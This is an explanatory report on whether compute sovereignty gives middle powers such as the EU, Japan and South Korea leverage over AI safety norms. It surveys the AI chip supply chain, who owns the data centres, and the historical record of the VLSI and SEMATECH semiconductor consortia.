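# Does compute sovereignty give middle powers influence over AI safety norms?

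## What do compute sovereignty and leverage over AI safety norms mean?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and American and Chinese companies dominate the supply. Compute sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain and use the compute it needs without another state being able to stop it. It is a matter of degree, and Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu observe in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that almost every Western democracy has adopted policies to increase it since 2022.

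Interest is strongest among middle powers, meaning advanced economies or blocs, other than the United States and China, that are too weak to lead frontier AI alone but strong enough to matter. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada are the usual examples. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* treats the wish to influence how others develop and govern AI as part of being a middle power in AI. Governments state this wish openly. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, the British technology secretary, Kendall (2026), tied AI sovereignty to "greater control and greater leverage" and said that true leverage comes from being "an indispensable partner". The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) raises the prospect of European infrastructure that can shape the standards of the next wave of technology.

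Some of those standards concern safety. An AI safety norm is a rule or settled practice, binding or voluntary, on how companies test, secure, report on and release frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. Whether domestic chips and data centres would give a middle power influence over these norms depends first on what is needed to make a model.

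### From chip to model

The process starts when engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or Google design a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). These chips, called AI accelerators, are built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's are tensor processing units (TPUs).

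Most chip design firms own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. In a foundry's factories, called fabs, machines print the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer, using lithography. Light projects a pattern onto a sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material below. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Chipmakers label each process generation in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. A newer generation packs in more transistors and uses less electricity per calculation. The leading edge is the most advanced generation in volume production.

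A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. South Korean firms are strong producers of this memory. Advanced packaging connects the processor and memory with very dense wiring. Server makers build the packaged chips into machines, and a data centre links thousands of these machines and supplies power and cooling.

Developers train a model on accelerators by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it over weeks or months and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces a file of weights that is easy to copy and move across a border. Running the model also takes accelerators, because every answer requires fresh computation.

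Governments have begun using compute to control AI because it is physical. According to Ansari, authorities can detect large training runs by their power use, exclude buyers from advanced chips, and quantify the computation. Data and algorithms are much harder to control. The supply chain also has several chokepoints, which are steps controlled by very few suppliers that buyers cannot easily replace or work around. ASML's machines are the best-known example.

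### Four tests of compute sovereignty

In official speeches and advertising, "sovereign" describes very different arrangements. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others sell under the name, and concludes that they often rearrange a customer's dependence rather than end it. Hawkins and colleagues make the idea more precise with three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory (the location test), what nationality the companies that own the data centres are (the ownership test), and what nationality the firms whose accelerators they use are (the chip test). Because chips age, it also makes sense to ask who can make replacements (the replacement test).

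In Norland, a hypothetical country, an American cloud company owns and runs a data centre with 20,000 Nvidia accelerators. The government paid part of the cost, and ministers call it the national AI facility.

Norland passes the location test. International law gives a state authority over conduct on its own territory, so Norland can inspect the site, tax it, forbid certain uses or cut the power. It fails the ownership test because American law applies to American companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes such operators as "jurisdictional hooks" for their home governments, and finds that American companies operate 48% by value of the 775 non-US data centre projects in its dataset. Norland also fails the chip test, since the US government can require an export licence for Nvidia's next shipment. It fails the replacement test because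 no Norland firm can design a comparable accelerator and no Norland fab could make one.

These failures would do damage at different speeds. If Washington ordered it, the cloud company could lock out Norland's users within a day, although Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim gives real control only with enforcement power and the company's cooperation. A ban on chip sales would leave the 20,000 accelerators running, because governments have no proven way to switch off chips remotely. Ansari ranks enforcement mechanisms built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms the paper assesses. But the accelerators would fall behind newer chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) already describes Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, as nearing the end of its life.

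Buying out the American owner would remove the quick danger to Norland but not the slow one. Japan is heading for roughly that position. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the cluster as still exposed to US jurisdiction. Buying from a factory outside America would not necessarily avoid US control either, because under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls extend to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software.

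Chip self-sufficiency, the strongest form of compute sovereignty, means that a state or bloc can both design and make its own AI accelerators. Only this form would fully satisfy the replacement test. The United States designs accelerators but is not self-sufficient, because it relies on Taiwanese fabs to make them. Governments seeking greater self-sufficiency have often turned to semiconductor consortia, which are joint research or production programmes of rival chip firms, usually with public money.

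The EU's official criteria give the four tests unequal weight. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels (Covington, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, Inside Global Tech, 2026). Level 1 requires infrastructure and customer data to be in the EU. Level 2 adds local staff and protection against foreign sanctions and trade controls. Level 3 requires European ownership, with exceptions for approved countries. Level 4 removes those exceptions and also requires control over the software. European-made hardware mainly earns bonus points in tenders, and the proposal suggests capping it and other kinds of "Union added value" at a combined 15 points out of 120.

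The Commission used a separate scale, which does cover chips, for a €180 million cloud contract in April 2026. Its top grade means "full sovereignty" and requires a European supply chain from hardware to software, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Of the four winning bidders, three were one grade below the top and the fourth was two below, as Webhosting.today's *The EU Just Defined What Sovereign Cloud Means* (2026) reported.

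### Where safety norms come from

No single body writes AI safety norms. Developers wrote many of the early ones, in frameworks such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks list the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes.

Law is harder to revise, though sometimes only slightly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The United States introduced reporting duties by executive order in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari points out that the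 EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own compute figures.

Safety norms also come from testing practice. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, without statutory backing, and other governments can come to expect the same checks. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work more slowly, turning broad duties like "adequate security" into steps that an auditor can verify. International declarations, such as the one governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, aren't binding, but they settle which risks governments agree to discuss. According to Ansari's survey, treaties that would verify compliance through hardware are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

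A middle power can intervene in this process at several points, but at nearly all of them it succeeds only if it changes what a foreign company or government decides.

### Four sources of leverage

A government has leverage when it can change the decisions of another government or a developer by granting or withholding something. Middle powers might have four sources of leverage.

Market access is the most familiar kind of leverage. A government with a large market can set conditions for selling there, and the influence this gives it over foreign developers is called regulatory reach. When companies extend the same conditions to their customers elsewhere, scholars call it the Brussels effect. This leverage acts directly on companies, but it is weaker when a developer would rather keep a product out of the market than change it.

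Whoever controls a hub that others depend on can cut them off from it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this the "chokepoint effect", and TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies it to compute. The threat of a cutoff gives a supplier leverage, but carrying it out means losing sales. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, also warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other sources.

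A state with its own frontier AI capability could regulate a leading developer under ordinary domestic law. It would also bring to negotiations something that other governments want access to or worry about. Britain arguably had the beginnings of this in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the failure to keep the company in British hands a major strategic loss.

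The remaining source of leverage is expertise that others want. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could discover new cyber vulnerabilities, the AI Security Institute tested and confirmed the claim, and Kendall reported that many countries were interested in working with Britain on such questions. Expertise can persuade but not compel, and a developer that dislikes the findings can stop sharing its models.

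Compute sovereignty is not itself on the list, but it could contribute. Domestic data centres might sustain a frontier developer, and withholding domestic chips would give a country leverage if foreigners came to depend on them. Having the chips guarantees neither a frontier developer nor foreign dependence.

### Freedom from coercion and influence over others

Political economists have long distinguished two meanings of power. Cohen's *Currency and State Power* defines autonomy as "an ability to act freely, without external constraint" and influence as getting others to act as one wishes. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) bases its policy on a similar distinction. It aims for "strategic autonomy", or avoiding excessive dependence on particular countries for essential goods, and "strategic indispensability", or expanding the fields in which other countries need Japan.

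For AI, freedom from coercion means that others cannot stop you, and influence means that you can change what others do. A state can have either without the other. Suppose Norland made all its own accelerators and sold none abroad. Nobody could cut it off, but developers in California would have no new reason to delay a release. The Netherlands is closer to the opposite case. Every leading-edge chipmaker depends on a Dutch company, but the Dutch economy runs its AI largely on American hardware. Brookings writes that Japan's industrial data and robotics "create leverage, not compute sovereignty".

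Compute sovereignty and leverage over AI safety norms affect each other. A government that fears losing its cloud services may hesitate to enforce a rule against the companies that supply them, or to use a chokepoint it holds. Disagreements about compute sovereignty are mostly about how much this hesitation matters.

Proponents argue that middle powers already have the market and the expertise to influence AI safety norms, and lack only the security to use them under pressure, which compute sovereignty would provide. The Commission lists embargoes, sanctions and monopoly pricing among the ways a foreign power could exploit Europe's dependence on a few cloud providers. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if countries have no fallback compute, others can disregard their rules when those rules matter most. It therefore recommends pooling a deliberately small amount of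 capacity, enough to make the rules credible. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". In June 2026, for example, an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Domestic compute would also give a regulator something to regulate. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) suggests that a state with AI compute on its own soil will probably find it easier to make AI systems follow its rules than a state without any.

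Sceptics reply that independence, even where a state could achieve it, gives other countries no reason to listen. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China. A middle power that spends money copying what others already make has less to spend on becoming hard to replace, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* warns of governments investing in areas where they can build neither resilience nor leverage. Liu (2026), at Cambridge's Bennett School, expects influence to come from trusted partnerships around complementary strengths, similar to the "managed interdependence" that Brookings (2026) had recommended earlier. Europe wrote the AI Act and Britain built its testing institute without frontier chips of their own. Influence would not necessarily serve safety either. Stanford FSI finds that debates about AI sovereignty are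 mostly about dependence, market concentration and access, and rarely about catastrophic risks, so a government that gained leverage might well use it to bargain for cheaper chips.

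## How much of the AI supply chain do middle powers control today?

To bargain with Washington or a developer, a middle power needs something it already holds or could soon build. Many countries hold a piece of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and records which of them each country's companies supply and which the country hosts on its territory. The two counts can differ widely. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, and Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Most European countries hold several positions in a few parts of the chain, while Japan holds a few positions in each of many parts.

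Counting supply-chain positions gives helium the same weight as lithography, so it doesn't show which positions other countries would struggle to replace. Market shares are a better guide, but a high share isn't the same as control. Liu and Turobov caution that the location of a company's headquarters or factory doesn't prove that a government controls what the company does.

### Chip design

Middle powers are weakest at the first step, chip design. *AI chip sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers the five largest designers of AI accelerators: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All are American except Huawei, which is Chinese, and together they account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea's Rebellions and Japan's Preferred Networks also design accelerators,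 but on a far smaller scale.

Engineers lay out these chips with specialised design software, mostly from three companies. Synopsys and Cadence are American, while Siemens EDA belongs to Siemens of Germany but grew out of an Oregon company, Mentor Graphics. When the US government restricted sales of design software to China in May 2025, Siemens had to cut off Chinese customers, as its American rivals did, until the US lifted the restriction in July. German ownership did not give the German government a say in the restriction. Britain's main asset in design is Arm, whose processor architecture Nvidia uses in the general-purpose chips that sit beside its accelerators. SoftBank, a Japanese group, owns most of Arm.

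### Fabrication, memory and packaging

TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung of South Korea had 6.4%, China's SMIC 5% and UMC, another Taiwanese company, 4%. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a broader market that includes companies making chips of their own design. Both figures understate TSMC's position in AI because they cover every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and appliances. Stanford HAI finds that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

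Samsung is the only other middle-power company at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), it had a 2-nanometre phone processor on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first 2-nanometre device. Being early has not brought Samsung many customers. Its difficulty is yield, the proportion of working chips on each wafer, and Counterpoint Research considers better yield the key to winning orders for advanced chips.

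South Korea is much stronger in high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of that market, Samsung 33%, and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which rounds the figures. The combined Korean share rose from 79% to 83% in a year. Access to this memory affects how much AI compute a chipmaker can produce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

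Advanced packaging takes place mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC has raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited the world's output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Taiwanese and South Korean companies dominate these two steps.

### Machines and materials

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography grew out of decades of European research and American-backed development. Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, which The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) attributes to ASML's success.

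German companies make essential parts of the same machine. Extreme ultraviolet light doesn't pass through glass, so the machine focuses it with mirrors, and only Carl Zeiss makes mirrors smooth enough. Trumpf supplies the laser that produces the light by striking droplets of tin. An ASML subsidiary in California builds the rest of the light source. ASML's monopoly therefore depends on Germany and the United States as well as the Netherlands, and any of the three governments could interrupt production.

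Japanese companies lead in materials. Firms such as Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer (around 90%, by common industry estimates). Shin-Etsu and SUMCO together produce about half of all silicon wafers. Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film in the base layers of high-performance chips. Tokyo Electron sells almost all the machines that coat wafers for extreme ultraviolet lithography. JSR is one of the few companies over which a government has something close to direct control, because a state-backed Japanese fund bought it in 2024.

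### Is Taiwan a middle power?

Middle powers fabricate nearly all leading-edge AI chips if Taiwan counts as one of them. Taiwan easily meets the economic half of the definition. If it is excluded, middle powers' share of the foundry market is Samsung's 6.4%.

Taiwan's diplomatic position is weaker than its industrial one. China claims the island, and the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and every EU member withhold formal recognition. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations or the OECD, and it did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. Because it is absent from most of the meetings where governments discuss AI safety norms, it cannot easily use its industrial position to gain a role in writing them.

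Taiwan also buys its weapons mainly from the United States, so it is an unlikely partner in any attempt to put pressure on Washington. In June 2026 its government was reportedly considering limits on AI chip sales to China that would bring its rules closer to American ones (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs*). A coalition of middle powers could hope for Taiwan's cooperation but would be unwise to count TSMC among its own assets.

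### Where the finished chips go

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries, including EU members, Japan, India and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18% or so. Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where chips end up because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwanese packaging plants.

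The gap is widening. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, citing the same research, that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Smuggling makes China's total hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute.

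The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, although it produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave the compute figure in an essay that 冯 (2026) summarised in September in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. Draghi was probably repeating an earlier estimate, because a bank newsletter, MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), had printed the same figures for the EU and the United States (75%) in February, crediting Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, had also found 75% for the United States, with 15% for China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares by then. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in such datasets as lower bounds, so the true Western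 shares may be a little smaller.

Draghi blames slow construction and scattered demand. Building a data centre takes 42 months in Germany and 24 in the United States, mostly because permits and grid connections take longer. Investors also want long contracts before they commit money. American cloud companies and AI developers sign such contracts, whereas European demand comes from millions of firms that tend to buy computing a year at a time. Nscale, which runs AI data centres in Europe, consequently sells most of its capacity to American buyers. Most of the data centres now under construction in Europe also serve American technology companies, so even the 5% figure overstates how much computing Europeans can use.

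### Who runs the data centres

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute is outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues' review of 775 projects provides the most detailed evidence on who operates data centres abroad.

The researchers built their sample in mid-2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and turned to Google and industry databases where the answer was unclear. They reviewed the extracted data by hand. The sample covers 123 countries and $360 billion of investment, some of it only planned. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the researchers used investment value as a rough substitute for compute.

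| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five projects, but these are the expensive ones. Public ownership didn't necessarily keep American companies out. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common in the sample, yet American companies had some role, as operator, supplier, funder or owner, in projects worth 93% of all AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

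Richardson and colleagues use these shares to estimate how much of the world's compute American law can reach. They start from an outside estimate that 54% of data centre capacity is in the United States. American operators run about 48% of the rest, which adds 22 percentage points, for a total of 76%. The share is probably higher for AI compute. If the United States has 72% of AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, and American companies run 56% of the 18% outside the United States and China, American law reaches about 82%.

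Over a third of the investment in the sample has no identified operator. If domestic companies run all of those projects, their share of the total would be 47%, almost equal to the American share. If those projects instead resemble the rest, the American share is closer to 75%. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have favoured those that governments advertise, and the data end in 2024, before much of the current building boom. The finding about chips is less sensitive to these problems because the accelerator market has so few suppliers.

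### Who can train a model

The location of chips matters less if they are too weak for the job. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins surveyed where the largest cloud companies rent out GPUs and sorted countries by the type of chip available. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips powerful enough to be useful for training advanced models. Those in the "Compute South" host older or weaker chips better suited to running models that someone else has trained. "Compute Deserts" host no AI chips in the public cloud at all. Most countries are at or near the bottom of this scale. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites an Oxford analysis in which only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI development.

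The classification affects what governments can regulate. A Compute North government can, in principle, inspect or halt a training run on its territory. A Compute South government can regulate how companies deploy a model, but only after the model is finished, and a Compute Desert government has no local machines to inspect. But a country can qualify as Compute North with a modest number of suitable chips, even if an American company owns all of them, as in Norland, and it will eventually fall into Compute South if it stops buying new ones.

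Middle powers have uneven control over the AI supply chain. Chipmakers everywhere would struggle to find substitutes if South Korea withheld memory, the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, Germany withheld mirrors or Japan withheld photoresist. But none of these countries could assemble a competitive accelerator from what its own companies make, and together they have only a small share of the world's finished compute.

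Middle-power governments have paid little attention to the parts of the supply chain they hold. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents from around the world and found that about a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four of its 137 elements: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data is hosted, and national datasets. A third of the elements did not appear in any document. The missing elements tend to be materials, design, packaging and networking equipment, which include several of the steps where middle powers are strongest.

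## Did SEMATECH and Japan's VLSI project succeed?

The two best-studied semiconductor consortia are Japan's Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project and SEMATECH (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology") in the United States. The VLSI project began in 1976, and American chipmakers and the US government founded SEMATECH in 1987, after Japan had pulled ahead. Both countries already had large chip industries, so a middle power that starts further behind should expect less from a similar consortium.

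A consortium can succeed by meeting its technical goals, raising its members' profits, increasing its country's share of the world market, or gaining influence over industry standards and roadmaps (the schedules that chip companies and their suppliers follow to plan future technology). Influence over standards is closest to influence over safety norms, but economists have mostly studied research spending and profits.

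### Japan's VLSI project

In the mid-1970s Japan was opening its computer and chip markets to imports under American pressure, and its companies expected IBM to build a new generation of computers around much denser chips. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, METI's predecessor, brought together five rivals for the VLSI project: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The project cost about ¥70 billion over four years, or roughly $300 million at the time. The government supplied about 40% of this as loans that the companies had to repay only if they profited from the results.

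Most of the work stayed inside the companies. A joint laboratory received no more than about a fifth of the budget. Around 100 researchers from the five companies and a government institute worked there on problems all the companies faced, such as drawing finer circuits with electron beams and understanding defects in silicon. The rest of the money went to two groups of company laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba, which developed chips. The five companies shared what they learned about tools and materials, but they did not have to give their closest rivals a finished product.

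Japan's VLSI project did well technically. It produced more than 1,000 patent applications and paid Nikon and Canon to develop steppers, lithography machines that print a circuit onto a wafer one section at a time. Within a decade, the two companies had taken the lead in lithography from American firms. The project's effect on profits is harder to see because all five members were conglomerates that also sold computers, appliances and other products.

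Japanese companies then took over the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. By common industry estimates, they made less than a fifth of the 4-kilobit chips sold in the mid-1970s, about 40% of the 16-kilobit chips that followed, and around 90% of the 256-kilobit chips a decade later. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that observers in both countries thought the project had greatly improved Japanese companies' technology, but it also cites a revisionist account by the economist Martin Fransman.

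The project was not the only cause of the rise. The 16-kilobit chips were on sale before the project ended, and American companies, which had cut investment in the 1975 recession, could not make enough of them when demand recovered. Japanese factories were also better run. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American production lines finished 80% to 90% of the wafers they started, while Japanese lines finished 98%. With the same equipment, Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time.

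Japan's dominance in memory chips gave it little bargaining power. In 1986, when Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, their government signed an agreement that let Washington monitor their prices. The following year Washington decided Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The politician Shintaro Ishihara argued in *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989) that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. No Japanese government tried it. Japan sold much of its output to Americans and relied on American forces for its defence, so a cutoff would probably have hurt Japan more than it helped.

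### When joint research works

Japan sponsored well over a hundred more consortia after the VLSI project, which makes statistical comparison possible. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), the first large study, found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research afterwards and were also more productive at it.

Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, covers consortia that formed between 1980 and 1992, too late to include the VLSI project. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. The researchers then counted each company's patents in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared members with similar companies that had not joined. An increase in members' patents alone would be weak evidence that a consortium worked, because governments tend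 to pick strong companies in promising fields, where patents would have increased anyway.

Patenting rose in both groups once a consortium began, but more among members. In the comparison that best allowed for lasting differences between companies and projects, members gained only about 5% in U.S. patents. Japanese companies applied for U.S. patents mainly for their better ideas, so these patents are a rough measure of useful inventions.

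Members' advantage shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from joint work, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members held back discoveries until the consortium closed so they could patent them alone.

Consortia did best when the research was basic and when their members already worked on similar technologies, which made it easier for one company to use what another had learned. They seemed to do worse when members sold competing products, though this result was less consistent. Neither a tightly run central laboratory nor, more surprisingly, the size of the budget made a clear difference. The researchers conclude that design matters more than money, but concede that poor data on spending could also explain the budget finding.

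The VLSI project's joint laboratory mostly fits this description. Its members worked on similar technologies and their shared research was fairly basic, although they competed fiercely. The leading chip companies of today's middle powers would fit it less well. A Dutch maker of lithography machines, a South Korean memory company and a Japanese supplier of photoresist rarely compete, which should help them cooperate, but they have very different expertise. Branstetter and Sakakibara acknowledge that combining very different technologies may bring benefits that their measure does not capture.

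### SEMATECH's change of plan

Japan's success alarmed the Pentagon. A 1987 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, treated the decline of American chipmakers as a possible threat to national security. The government agreed to pay half the cost of the SEMATECH consortium, which had a budget of about $200 million a year. According to Moore, the public share totaled about $850 million.

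SEMATECH did not admit foreign companies. Its 14 founding members were AT&T, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so companies with sales below $100 million paid more than 1% and those with sales above $1.5 billion paid less. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that smaller chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Texas.

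SEMATECH planned to run its own production lines, where members would learn to manufacture better. Its bylaws barred it from selling chips. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a first phase using circuit features 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), a second using 0.5-micron features from 1990, and a third that would bring world leadership. The lines were to make one kind of memory chip using IBM technology and another using AT&T technology.

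The plan soon ran into problems. By Moore's account, some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which nobody had intended. By then it had spent heavily on the lines, with few results.

From about 1990 SEMATECH turned its attention to the companies that made chipmaking equipment. Many were small, single-product American firms that were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Irwin and Klenow cite figures showing that SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers grew from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. SEMATECH paid for better machines, tested them for all its members and taught suppliers quality control. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left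 in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had given up developing processes for advanced chips to hand out grants.

At first SEMATECH tried to keep the benefits for its members. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Equipment makers and outside chipmakers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991. Members kept only the right to buy first, which put them six to nine months ahead. Even with half its funding from the government, the consortium could not easily stop its suppliers from selling to others.

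SEMATECH reached its targets for smaller circuits, and by early 1993 it could make 0.35-micron features using only American equipment. But it failed in lithography, the step it most needed to rescue. It spent tens of millions of dollars supporting GCA, the American company that had pioneered the stepper, but chipmakers kept buying from Nikon and Canon, and GCA's owner closed it in 1993. *Collaborative R&D*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that joint research cannot by itself make up for weak manufacturing, marketing or management.

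### Did members spend more on research or less?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether the public money had achieved anything the companies would not have achieved on their own. They compared two explanations for why a chipmaker would join SEMATECH.

The "commitment" hypothesis holds that companies do too little research when their competitors share the benefits. If Intel pays to improve a machine that AMD can also buy, Intel bears the whole cost and gets part of the benefit. A consortium commits every member to pay for such research, so members should spend more on research in total. The hypothesis also supports a subsidy, because each company would still prefer to leave and let the others pay.

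Under the "sharing" hypothesis, a consortium reduces duplicated work. Instead of testing the same machine in 14 laboratories, 14 companies can test it once together, so members should spend less in total. If this is right, Irwin and Klenow see no reason for taxpayers to contribute, because the companies gain from sharing even without a subsidy.

Their model shows how large the saving could be. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1% of their sales in dues and the government matches the total. Every member can then use research worth 28% of one company's sales. If a dollar spent at SEMATECH is worth only θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own spending by 28θ% of sales and learn just as much. Including dues, its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. The commitment hypothesis, by contrast, predicts a rise of up to 1% of sales.

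Irwin and Klenow compared research spending, as a share of sales, between SEMATECH members and non-members. They used accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, including six that had belonged to SEMATECH. This excluded IBM, AT&T and other members that mainly sold something else. The comparison allowed for each company's age, its usual level of spending and the state of the industry in each year.

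Members spent between 1 and 1.8 percentage points of sales less on research than the comparison predicted. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical, which came to about $300 million a year, three times the annual subsidy. In their formula, this implies that θ was only about 0.09, meaning that a dollar of SEMATECH's research was worth nine cents of a member's own. Membership still paid because each company could use the results of $28 of research for every dollar it put in.

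The result supports the sharing hypothesis and weakens the case for the subsidy. Irwin and Klenow also asked members how joining had affected their research spending. Only five replied. Three said it had made no difference, and two said it had let them spend less.

Seven years later, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the study using some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Two sets of estimates were swapped in the published table, and one figure appeared as −1.04 instead of −0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors.

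Flamm and Wang then corrected the sample, added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the answer became less certain. Using one method, they estimated that membership eventually cut research spending by an amount equal to between 4% and almost 9% of sales, depending on which companies they included. The upper figure is hard to believe, since members spent only about 11% of sales on research. Using another method, based on year-to-year changes, they found long-run effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced members' spending "somewhat" and that their model does not describe the industry well.

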